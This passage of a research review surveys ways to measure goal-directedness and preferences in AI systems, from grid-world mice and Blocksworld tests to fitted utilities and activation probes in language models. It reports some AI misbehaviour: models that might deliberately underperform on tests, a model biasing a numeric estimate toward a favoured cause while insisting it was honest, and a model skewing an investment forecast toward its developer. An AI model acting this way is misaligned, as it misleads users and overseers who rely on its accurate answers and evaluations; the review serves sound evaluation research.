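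One theorem relates the scores for different variables. If a system's decisions are connected to a later outcome only through some intermediate variables, its score for those variables is at least as high as its score for the outcome. A system that is goal-directed about what happens next week must therefore also be goal-directed about what happens tomorrow, so researchers needn't look arbitrarily far ahead to find evidence. However, scores can rise as the chosen variables get closer to the actions, and they become trivial when the variables are the actions themselves.

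The score also depends on the situations in which researchers observe the system. If the cheese is always on the left, the mouse that always turns left scores as high for pursuing cheese as the mouse that follows the cheese. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and so spend their time in different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring MEG after interventions, which Kenton and colleagues use in their causal definition of agents, but leave this for later work.

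Computing the measure requires running many policies in the system's environment, which takes a lot of computation, but researchers have applied the methods most similar to it in environments much more complex than grids. Gleave and Toyer describe versions of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning that learn rewards for continuous control tasks in a physics simulator.

### The objections of Rajcic and Søgaard

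Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. Their example is the grid with no cheese, where every mouse scores zero. In a footnote, they reply that zero is also the highest score available, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. This is true, but the definition gives them all zero goal-directedness. A better objection would be that a mouse searching every corner for cheese also scores zero. MacDermott and colleagues can answer that a low score means a lack of evidence for a goal, not the lack of a goal.

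Another example replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the result depends on how one models the situation, because the mouse's choices might lead to different states with the same utility. The score is zero either way. If the choices lead to different states, the theorem about outcomes a system can't affect doesn't strictly apply, but the reasoning behind it does, because every policy still has the same average utility. The mouse would score above zero only for a different goal, such as entering the black hole from the left.

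Their objection about the granularity of goals is stronger. It is unclear whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and whether legal ownership of the cheese would satisfy it. If cheese is the only food in the grid, "wants cheese" and "wants food" predict the same moves and get the same score. This problem arose in CliffWorld, where a narrow goal explained the behaviour better than the reward the policy was optimal for. Experiments could answer many of these questions. Adding bread to the grid would distinguish wanting cheese from wanting food, and blocking the nearest goal squares in CliffWorld would show whether the agent heads for the others. But MEG doesn't indicate which of these tests to run, and a goal such as legal ownership may be hard to express as a variable.

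Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice in the grid, each of which can smell the cheese and observe the other's decision. The arrows between the decisions form a loop, so the probabilities no longer factorise as the causal model requires. However, mice that decide simultaneously can't see each other's choices beforehand, and if they take turns, the arrows run forward in time and the loop disappears. Working out what two ideally rational mice would do against each other takes a lot of computation. It isn't necessary for scoring one mouse if the other has a fixed policy, as a frozen neural network does, because the second mouse is then part of the environment. If the second mouse learns, the objection holds, because trying out other policies for the first mouse would change how the second behaves.

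Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from these cases, and from problems with examining networks' internals, that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their experiments used up to 1,000 small linear networks, each trained on one of two tasks. Probes could not identify from a network's weights which task it had learned, and Rajcic and Søgaard infer that goals are not directly encoded. But weights determine behaviour, so any difference in what the two groups do must be present in the weights in some form. The experiment shows that these probes failed to find it, which Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge is possible.

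*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) makes a similar claim about agency in general, arguing that whether something is an agent depends on arbitrary commitments, such as where to draw its boundary and which causal variables to use. The example of the five mice partly supports this, since the mouse that always follows the cheese scores 0.69 or zero depending on the chosen variable. But speed also depends on a frame of reference, and people who agree on the frame will measure the same speed. Similarly, the MEG score is fixed once researchers have chosen the variables, the class of utility functions and the situations. The analogy is imperfect, because physics has exact rules for converting speeds between frames, while MEG has only the inequality about intermediate variables.

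Rajcic and Søgaard would rather watch many agents interact in realistic simulations, without attributing goals to them. They still accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful heuristics in suitable settings.

### Trained networks

No one appears to have published a maximum entropy score for a large trained network. MacDermott and colleagues hoped to apply the measure to a neural network agent, using utility functions that take the network's internal states as input. Arghal and colleagues cite the measure but use others to study GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. They had the model navigate 300 grids, ten times each, and recorded the fraction of moves that were optimal, the entropy of the moves and their divergence from an optimal policy. The model did worse on larger grids and on grids with more walls.

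MEG might help explain one of their results. They put a useless key in a grid that had no door. The model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards it. When one of two equally short routes had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67 per cent of the time. Under a utility function that rewards only reaching the goal, detours towards the key count only as lost utility. The unknown-utility algorithm could test whether a function that also assigns some value to keys predicts the moves better. The grids suit this test well because they are fully observable and each move has a certain result. A high score for keys would still need careful interpretation, because the prompt explained what keys are for and may have led the model to treat this one as useful.

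*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits a similar model of choice to trained networks. Its 108 agents learned to navigate to coloured shapes, with one goal object in each training environment. The researchers then offered them pairs of objects, which training had not prepared them for. They gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of preferring A to B as 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)), which is the formula from the mouse example with scores in place of utilities. They tested the fit by checking how often the scores predicted which object an agent would choose more often in pairs left out of the fitting. This tests for a goal outside the training situations, where a MEG score from training gives no guarantee. The model can also fail, because no set of scores fits an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

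## Goal-directedness as full use of one's capabilities

For a known goal, maximum entropy goal-directedness can't tell low effort from low skill, so a weak system doing its best can look less goal-directed than a strong one that hardly tries. Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to measures of this kind in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. Arghal and colleagues give the same warning about behavioural tests like their own grid-world study, since consistent failure may only reflect limited ability.

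Everitt and colleagues instead ask how far a system uses the capabilities it has towards the goal in its instructions. Their score is a ratio:

goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (full-use return − random return)

The return is whatever the task rewards, such as the height of a tower. The random return is the average return from random choices, and the full-use return is the average return expected from a system that fully uses the same capabilities. A system scores 1 if it uses its capabilities fully, 0 if it performs at chance, and below 0 if it does worse than chance.

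Suppose four blocks are 10, 9, 8 and 7 cm high, and the task is to stack two of them into the tallest possible tower. The best tower is 19 cm, and a random pair averages 17 cm. Models A and B both build towers that average 18 cm, so an ordinary benchmark would rank them equal. When A only has to measure the blocks, its estimates are good enough to identify the two tallest every time. Its full-use return is therefore 19, and its goal-directedness score is (18 − 17)/(19 − 17) = 0.5. B measures badly even when measuring is its only task, and towers based on its estimates would average 18 cm, so its score is (18 − 17)/(18 − 17) = 1.

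The ratio is unstable for very weak systems. If a third model's full-use return were only 17.2 cm, a 0.1 cm change in the height of its actual towers would change its score by 0.5. Rajcic and Søgaard think the approach could in theory handle some of their odd cases, including a stone that craves cheese but cannot move. The stone's three returns are identical, so its score is zero divided by zero. Leaving the score undefined seems right, since something with no relevant ability gives no evidence of how hard it is trying.

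### The block-building tasks

Everitt and colleagues tested language models in Blocksworld, a simulated table of blocks that a model moves by typing commands. There were four main tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | Subtasks that set the full-use return |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest tower from two of them | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive Effort | Given the heights, divide all the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible | Listing, evaluating and selecting arrangements |
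| Plan and Execute | The same, but also build the towers | The same three, plus building |
| Combined | The same, but without being told the heights | All five |

With three, four or five blocks, there are 3, 7 or 15 ways to make two towers, so a careful model could check them all. In the last two tasks, the environment also sometimes carries out a different command from the one the model gave, or interrupts with an irrelevant passage about large language models.

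To find out what a model was capable of, the researchers gave it each subtask separately. A simulation then combined the results into a full-use return. For Cognitive Effort, it works like this:

1. Take the block heights from one of the model's runs, and draw a number of arrangements from its results in the listing subtask.
2. Pick that many arrangements at random, and add to each one's height an error drawn from the evaluation subtask.
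3. Take the arrangement that now looks best, and misplace as many blocks as the model did in a randomly drawn run of the selection subtask.
4. Record the height of the lower tower.

The simulation repeats these steps 10,000 times and takes the average. For Plan and Execute, it also samples a building error, and for the Combined task it adds an error to the estimated height of each block.

In the simpler Information Gathering task, the model can measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading contains random error. To calculate the full-use return, the simulation adds errors from the model's own height estimates to the true heights, then stacks the two blocks that are tallest with those errors included.

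In one run with four blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, then measured the two that appeared tallest, a and d, three more times each and correctly stacked them. Its readings for block a included 9.68, 10.20 and 9.82 cm, but also 7.08 cm. With only the 7.08 cm reading, it would have ranked a below both b and c and built the wrong tower. In a run of the Combined task, the same model measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, but built a suboptimal tower without taking more.

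### Results from March and April 2025

The researchers tested eight models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash from Google DeepMind; GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI; and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. Each model did every task and subtask 30 times with each number of blocks. The researchers left out reasoning models because they often made up the environment's replies. They also excluded runs that didn't finish within about 100 steps, mostly from the smaller models. Such runs could reflect a lack of either ability or effort, so excluding them may have biased the smaller models' scores in either direction.

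Most models scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, scoring above 0.95, and even GPT-4 scored above 0.7. The top two seemed to fall slightly short on Information Gathering and the Combined task, but the difference was too small to be certain. Everitt and colleagues emphasise that models fell short on such modest tasks. With scores this high, however, the test is nearly saturated and leaves little room to detect whether later models are more goal-directed.

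Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Taking fewer can be sensible, as when Gemini 1.5 Pro stopped measuring the two blocks that looked short. Everitt and colleagues accept that it would have been justified if the models had still arranged the blocks optimally, but most models didn't.

The scores also differed from task performance. No model completed the Plan and Execute task perfectly, yet Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on it because they built as well within the larger task as they did in isolation. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built almost perfectly in isolation but did no better than the other models on the whole task, so they scored lower.

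The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as evidence that goal-directedness is a fairly general property of a model. They compared this ranking with two simpler tests of persistence. In the first, a tower of 15 blocks collapsed at a preset height, and the model could rebuild it or give up. In the second, the model only had to estimate a height, and they counted how many measurements it took. The results mostly matched the ranking, except for the three Gemini models in the first test and Gemini 1.5 Flash in the second. With only eight models, this is modest evidence for a stable trait.

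Encouragement had a small effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on Information Gathering when told to "really go for it" and worse, especially with five blocks, when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, its return was far below what it would have achieved by fully using its capabilities, although it was one of the two highest-scoring models overall.

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) found a similar asymmetry in five models of about the same age. Prompts that called a task futile or meaningless reliably made answers shorter and worse, while threats, encouragement and promises of money had mixed effects. One of the discouraging prompts told the model there was "no point in trying hard", so a model that wrote less may have been following a hint.

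### Does the full-use return measure ability?

The calculation assumes that models use their full capabilities on the subtasks. If a model falls short there too, its estimated full-use return will be too low and its score too high. A model that fell equally short on every task would score 1, and so might one that deliberately underperformed on every test. Everitt and colleagues argue that short subtasks require less goal-directedness than long tasks, because if the subtasks required as much, the models would have shown no shortfall beyond the effects of a longer conversation. This supports the claim that models used more of their capabilities on the subtasks, but not that they used all of them.

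The problem is clearest in height estimation. Measurements are unlimited and carry no penalty, so any model that can average numbers could estimate a height to any desired precision. Gemini 1.5 Flash stopped after three readings in one run and was 0.2 cm off. The researchers treat such errors as a limit on ability when they calculate the full-use return, but they treat the number of readings in the same subtask as a sign of goal-directedness when they test persistence.

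Models can also fall short because they have difficulty combining the subtasks. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, although on three of the four tasks they needed a hint that the first arrangement might not be the best. They also led the Gemini models through the subtasks in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, so the length of the conversation explains little of the shortfall, except in some settings for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

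In that check, however, the researchers told the model what to do next. Deciding when to stop measuring, or keeping to a plan after an interruption, may be an ability in itself. In one run of Plan and Execute, a model correctly planned to leave block a on its own and stack b with c. After the environment switched one of its commands, the model stacked a on c, and the lower tower ended up at 5.1 cm instead of 8.9 cm. This looks more like confusion than lack of effort. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how language-model agents fail, similarly finds that agents that get most individual steps right often fail the task as a whole.

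The simulation also draws the error for each subtask independently. In another invented example, a task has two steps and a model succeeds at each 80 per cent of the time, so the simulation predicts that it will complete both 64 per cent of the time. But if the model fails at both steps on the same hard layouts, it will complete the task 80 per cent of the time. With a random return of zero, its score is then 0.80/0.64 = 1.25.

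No system can use more ability than it has, so a true score above 1 means that the estimate of its ability was too low. Correlated errors could cause this, and so could the simulation's method, which considers arrangements in random order while a model may start with the most promising ones. Everitt and colleagues add that a model might find the larger task more motivating than the subtasks, or notice an earlier mistake while working on a later step. These effects could raise the score enough to hide a lack of effort, so even a score of 1 is weak evidence that a model fully uses its abilities.

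The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, and a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing that goal effectively. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model lacks goals.

### Similar tests on newer models

All eight models are long superseded, and other researchers do not seem to have repeated the experiment on their successors. The closest later test, *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, October 2026), gave five models a simulated laboratory with a budget of 60 noisy measurements and asked them to find the best of 160,000 candidates. For each measurement, a model could test a new candidate or retest an earlier one.

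On an artificial set of candidates, two simple scripted strategies used 24 and 38 per cent of their measurements to re-measure candidates. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only 14 per cent this way, and in 78 per cent of its runs it had measured its final choice just once. GPT-6.1 Sol used 44 per cent, while Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used between 75 and 94 per cent. On average, all five models chose worse candidates than either script did. On data from a real protein, GPT-6.1 Sol did slightly better than the best script, though the margin was uncertain.

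The three models that kept re-testing would look highly goal-directed by the measurement count that Everitt and colleagues use. Their problem was that they had too few new candidates to try. When Karim and Keon gave them a list of ten candidates, the models repeated far fewer measurements, and two of them made much better final choices on the protein data. Rewording the prompt made little lasting difference.

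More reasoning did not ensure better use of measurements either. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes produced over 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning before a single round, but still tended to rely on single readings. This is a problem for studies that measure effort by the amount of text, such as *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which acknowledges that the measure is only a proxy.

Karim and Keon compare every model with the same scripts and don't estimate what each model could do at full effort, so their results can't be converted into goal-directedness scores. Effort and ability are also hard to separate in *OdysseyArena* (2026), which classifies 47 failed runs of Gemini 3 Pro Preview on long interactive tasks. In 38 runs the model settled too early on a poor strategy, which could reflect a lack of effort. In 27 it failed to use evidence it had gathered, which is more plausibly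 a limit on ability. At least 18 runs had both problems.

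## Goals as consistent preferences in language models

Everitt and colleagues measure how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue the goal in its prompt. A model might also favour some outcomes over others regardless of its prompt. To look for such goals, researchers can use a definition from decision theory, under which a system has goals if its choices between outcomes are consistent enough for a utility function to represent them.

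### Cycles and lotteries

Consistent preferences must be complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two outcomes, the system prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if a system that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. For any finite list of outcomes, a utility function U can represent preferences that meet both conditions, with U(x) greater than U(y) exactly when the system prefers x to y.

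Suppose a system picks a kayak over a parrot, the parrot over a coffee mug, and the mug over the kayak. No utility function over these three outcomes fits those choices, because it would have to satisfy U(kayak) > U(parrot) > U(mug) > U(kayak), which makes U(kayak) greater than itself. Reversing any one of the choices removes the cycle. A system that flipped a coin for each pair would produce a cycle one time in four, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles.

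The third condition is that the utility of a lottery, which gives each outcome some probability, must equal the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If $0 has utility 0 and $100 has utility 1, an even chance of either has utility 0.5. A system that gives $40 a utility of 0.6 should take the $40, and one that gives it 0.4 should gamble. Both systems rank the three amounts in the same order, so only a choice involving a lottery can distinguish them.

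A program can easily meet the first two conditions without having anything like a goal. For example, a program that always picks the alphabetically first option never produces a cycle. It fails the third condition because it ranks a lottery by its wording, so the lottery may not rank between its prizes.

### Fitting utilities to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied this definition to 23 language models. They wrote 500 outcomes, including receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, an asteroid devastating the Earth, and the model becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question 20 times, ten with the outcomes in each order. They fitted the utilities to 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs, concentrating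 on pairs whose utilities looked close or that contained rarely compared outcomes.

Real choices are noisy, so the researchers gave each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose every variance is 0.5. A model that picks the kayak over the parrot 84 per cent of the time has means that differ by 1, and one that picks the parrot over the mug 69 per cent of the time has means that differ by 0.5. The model should therefore pick the kayak over the mug about 93 per cent of the time. If it doesn't, these utilities don't describe it well.

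GPT-4o's fitted utilities correctly predicted 92.0 per cent of its preferences on pairs left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3 per cent for a simulated system that answered at random. Across models, accuracy correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge that Mazeika and colleagues use as their measure of scale. They report that the probability of a preference cycle fell below 1 per cent in the largest models, although the log-probability they give for GPT-4o, −1.61, corresponds to about 2.5 per cent if the logarithm is base ten.

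More capable models also came closer to the lottery condition. The average gap between a lottery's utility and the expected utility of its prizes correlated at −0.87 with MMLU scores, and at −0.68 when the models had to work out the probabilities themselves. In one such case, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average over the possible candidates. The test is demanding because the utility scale comes from how often a model chooses one outcome over another, and that scale need not apply to choices involving risk.

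Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". Their random baseline shows that the answers are not noise, but they also found that a prompt can change the ranking. When a model answered as various American politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. A consistent ranking may therefore belong to one of the many characters a network can play.

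### Option order, wording and exchange rates

Some answers depend on which option comes first. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders. When the researchers raised the sum to $10,000 or lowered it to $1,000, its choice no longer depended on the order. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick "B" when it had no clear preference.

Mazeika and colleagues reply that a model that always picks the same letter is expressing indifference when it has to choose. Averaging over the two orders turns such answers into a 50–50 preference, and this made the fitted utilities considerably more accurate across many models. Accuracy would also improve if models had a bias towards one letter that showed whenever their preference was weak. Averaging seems a reasonable correction under either explanation. Order effects were also rarer in larger models.

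They also tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with prompts in seven languages, with typing errors, with different questions and labels, and in the middle of long software-engineering logs. The utilities correlated strongly across all these versions. However, the list of options includes both an asteroid impact and a coffee mug, so many of the comparisons are easy. Those could keep the correlation high even if close choices changed.

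A more basic problem is that a forced choice makes a model produce a preference even if it had none before the question. The high accuracy on new pairs shows that the answers follow a common ranking, but not that the ranking has any effect when nobody asks for it. The outcomes are also ambiguous. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a model that believes cancer has already been cured may assign little utility to the news that it has been.

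The objections matter most for the paper's exchange rates. The researchers fitted a curve of the form U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of N lives in each country, and calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If a model's utilities depend only weakly on the number of lives, a slight preference between countries can produce an extreme exchange rate. For example, if a is 0.1 for both countries and every variance is 0.5, the model picks ten lives over one life in the same country only 59 per cent of the time. A 59 per cent preference for Japan at equal numbers then produces a rate of ten to one. Such a model would be close to indifferent, whereas "willing to trade" suggests a firm policy. Whether this explains GPT-4o's result depends on its fitted values of a.

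### From choices to behaviour

Mazeika and colleagues made a first attempt to connect the utilities with other behaviour. They asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and checked whether the models chose the option with the highest utility. The largest models did so more than 60 per cent of the time. However, these are still questions about preferences, with more possible answers.

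They also trained a small Llama model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. Its open-ended answers maximised its utilities 36.6 per cent of the time before training and 30.0 per cent afterwards. Because the old and new preferences already had a lot in common, the fall might have been this small even if the answers had ignored the new utilities completely.

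Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a stricter test. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted choices between new pairs with an average accuracy of 94.4 per cent. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations. Each prompt described a competition in which, if the model's text won, the sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 1,000 people of some nationality from a terminal illness. A panel of three language models compared pairs of texts without seeing what the sponsor had promised. The table shows the results, excluding ties.

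| First text | Second text | How often the first text won |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high | Outcome the model ranked low | 51.2% |
| Added instruction to make a strong effort | No such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer in the prompt | "Skilled" writer in the prompt | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when told to, but promising an outcome they ranked high had no detectable effect. Larger differences in utility didn't produce one, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. Even the promise of 1,000 saved lives produced no better work than a competition with no stated outcome, which counts against the explanation that the models worked equally hard for every outcome because most were good. Harmful outcomes did make their texts worse, so the models didn't ignore the sponsor altogether. Zhou and Ackerman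 conclude that consistent choices are not evidence of preferences that motivate a model in other tasks. They didn't test the most advanced models, and their result doesn't rule out a small effect.

Other studies also find that preferences depend on how researchers measure them. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared standard questionnaires from behavioural economics with strategic games. Models gave more weight to their partner's payoff and to the environment in the questionnaires than in the games.

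One response is to infer preferences from decisions. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models medical cases and asked separately for the probability of illness and for a diagnosis. They used the two answers to estimate how much weight each model gave to each kind of mistake. For example, a model that diagnoses illness whenever the probability exceeds 20 per cent is treating a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm, leaving aside its option to defer the decision. The models were substantially but imperfectly consistent. When asked how they would weigh the mistakes, they gave answers that didn't match their decisions well. The definition can therefore describe a model's decisions in one kind of task even when the model's account of its preferences is wrong.

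*AI Revealed Preferences* makes twenty models perform the tasks they pick, which answers the complaint that nothing depended on the choice. All of the models had similar preferences, for instance for explaining concepts and for troubleshooting. However, they still expressed a preference only when someone offered them a choice.

### Preferences that affect other answers

There is also evidence that models' preferences influence answers where they shouldn't. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that a bet would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models' estimates shifted towards the good cause. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million, revised its estimate several times while insisting that it was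 being honest, and finished at 36 million, below the threshold of 40 million.

In another experiment, Betley and colleagues asked models how much they liked various leisure activities, then asked them in a separate conversation to pick one of two activities at random for a user. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked the activities they had rated higher. These models' stated preferences predicted their behaviour in a different task, whereas Zhou and Ackerman did not find such a link.

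The two results are compatible because a model can favour a good cause by changing one number, or an activity by naming it, whereas writing a better essay is a slow and uncertain way to obtain a sponsor's money. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that preferences predicted models' donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well the models performed tasks.

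The strongest test of the definition would fit utilities to a model's choices and check whether those utilities predict its behaviour in multi-step agentic tasks where nobody has asked about its preferences. No one appears to have published such a test. The nearest result is an exploratory experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. If the same effect appears in other tasks, it would be evidence against the view that preferences affect only the content of an answer.

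### What does a chatbot want?

Goldstein and Lederman (2025) approach this question through interpretationism, a family of views that includes Dennett's intentional stance. On these views, a system has whatever desires are part of the best overall interpretation of its behaviour. Forced choices are then only part of the evidence, and a consistent ranking doesn't establish what the system wants if another set of desires explains the rest of its behaviour better. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider internal representations as well as dispositions to act.

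One rival interpretation is that a chatbot wants to give its user a suitable reply. When asked which of two outcomes it would prefer, it gives the answer that fits the character of a decent assistant, and its answers form a consistent ranking because that character is consistent. This also explains why instructions to try harder improved the essays while promised outcomes didn't. On this reading, the fitted utilities describe what the chatbot thinks it should say about kayaks and asteroids, so there is no reason to expect them to guide its work.

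The giraffe estimates are harder to interpret. A Qwen model reasoned that the user wanted the donation to go to a good cause, so its biased figure could still have been an attempt to please. Claude Opus 4.6 described the bet as an attempt to manipulate it and decided to ignore it, but its estimate still moved. Claude Opus 4.8 is an even clearer case. It gave a lower probability of the AI bubble popping when the user was considering investing in Anthropic than in OpenAI. An investor wants an accurate forecast in both cases, so a preference for Anthropic would explain the difference, but a desire to give suitable replies doesn't.

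## Looking for goals in a network's internal activity

A chatbot's answers can fit several accounts of its goals. Researchers can examine its activations to try to choose between these accounts, but they need some idea of what a goal would look like there. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) use classifiers to learn this. They define goal-directedness by the kind of reward a policy suits, then train classifiers to recognise it, first in policies and later in a language model's activations.

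### Policies that suit sparse rewards

The definition compares different ways of generating policies. Random sampling picks an arbitrary action for each state. Dense sampling gives every state a random reward between −1 and 1, then takes a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for those rewards. Sparse sampling does the same but gives rewards to only some of the states. A policy's score is the ratio of its probabilities under two of these methods, for example

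G(policy) = P(policy given sparse sampling) / P(policy given dense sampling)

Sparse rewards serve as a proxy for simple goals. For any behaviour, there is a reward function that fits it, but functions with few rewards can fit fewer behaviours. A policy that does well on a sparse reward function may also have to look further ahead, because the nearest reward can be many steps away.

Suppose a mouse lives in two squares, A and B, and at each step either stays or moves to the other. It has four possible policies, and random sampling gives each a probability of 1/4. Dense sampling gives each square a random reward and picks the best policy, which is to go to the better square and stay there. "Settle on A" and "settle on B" therefore each have a probability of 1/2, while "always stay" and "always move" have a probability of zero. The ratio of a policy's probability under dense sampling to its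 probability under random sampling is 2 for the first two policies and 0 for the other two.

Larger environments have too many policies to list, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on equal numbers of policies from two sampling methods. If the classifier outputs a probability c that a policy came from the method in the numerator of G, Bayes' rule gives G = c/(1 − c). For "settle on A", an ideal classifier would output 2/3, which gives the correct ratio of 2.

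### From small environments to Llama

Xu and Rivera started with 10,000 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and four actions. Their classifiers could distinguish policies that were optimal for sparse rewards from random ones, mainly because the optimal policies stayed put less often and kept more states within reach. The same features were not enough to distinguish sparse from dense sampling. In environments where actions had random results, the optimal policies for 10,000 reward functions were almost all different. Almost any policy is then optimal for some reward function, so nearly every policy would get a similar score.

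The next test used Taxi, a game in which a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger. Classifiers learned to distinguish 50 policies trained on sparse rewards from 50 trained on dense ones. Xu and Rivera then took policies trained on the game's real reward and changed 70 to 80 actions in each, so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers' ratings stayed roughly the same. They also didn't change when the researchers swapped the actions in pairs, so that the taxi drove north instead of south and east instead of west. The classifiers had apparently learned to detect how often a policy leaves the taxi where it is.

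For the language-model test, Xu and Rivera fine-tuned copies of Meta's Llama-2-7B on school maths problems. Some copies learned from every token of the text, and others from only one or ten random tokens. A classifier trained on the activations of these copies also worked on models fine-tuned on a different set of maths problems, recognising those trained on every token with over 70 per cent accuracy. It rated the ten-token models between the one-token and every-token models.

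But the analogy with sparse rewards is loose. A sparse reward in a game can force a policy to look ahead, whereas predicting one random token takes no more foresight than predicting all of them. The one-token models also had much less to learn from, and the classifier may have detected that difference instead. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that the classifier may have picked up side effects of fine-tuning.

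Nobody knows independently which networks are goal-directed, and more data would not change that. The labels only record what kind of training each network received. When the looping taxis failed to score lower, Xu and Rivera counted this against their classifiers, but they also questioned whether the test used a good definition of incoherence. Without known examples of goal-directed networks, either the classifiers or the definition could be at fault.

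### What GPT-OSS-20B knows about the grid

Arghal and colleagues avoid the need for such labels by giving a model an explicit goal and checking whether its moves and activations fit that goal. They gave GPT-OSS-20B a grid drawn in text, with A marking the model's position and G the goal, and had it choose one move at a time. The share of optimal moves fell from 97 per cent on 7-by-7 grids to 79 per cent on 15-by-15 grids, and from 100 per cent without obstacles to 67 per cent in mazes.

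Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was not relying on a simple habit such as favouring moves up and to the right. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. In the grids with a useless key and no door, about 97 per cent of its moves were optimal, so it rarely detoured towards the key.

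To find out what the model represented, Arghal and colleagues recorded its activations just before it began to reason. They trained a probe to use these activations and the coordinates of a square to say whether the square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. A small neural network used as the probe was right about 70 per cent of the time. On 11-by-11 grids it was right 75.7 per cent of the time, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe. The neural-network probe found the goal square in 83 to 99 per cent of cases and the agent's square in 72 to 100 per cent, but identified walls less reliably. It often gave squares next to the goal or agent the same label, though its best single guesses were less than two squares off on average, even on the largest grids.

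The study doesn't report results for the same probe on an untrained network. Because the prompt contains the whole grid, some of this accuracy may not depend on anything the model learned.

### Wrong for the world, right for the map

Suppose the goal is directly above the agent, but the model's internal map puts it one square to the left. Moving left is then a mistake in the real grid, but it makes sense given the map. Behavioural measures count the move as a failure to pursue the goal. By decoding the map, researchers can distinguish errors about the world from a lack of goal-directedness.

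Arghal and colleagues found that, on average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. The figure was 88 per cent in grids with few obstacles and 37 per cent in mazes. They conclude that inaccurate representations explain a substantial share of the model's failures.

The share of wrong moves that look right on the decoded map needs to be compared with chance. A map with errors in random directions would also make some wrong moves look right, because two of the four moves are optimal in an open grid with the goal diagonally ahead. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better overall, with about 87 per cent of them optimal in the real grid and 82.5 per cent optimal on the decoded map. On 7-by-7 grids, 48 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were optimal on the map, while 87 per cent of the moves that were wrong on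 the map were optimal in the real grid.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the decoding loses information by reducing a blurred position to a single square. When they allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps fitted the agent's moves better than the real grid did. But extra candidates also make more moves count as optimal, which accounts for part of the improvement.

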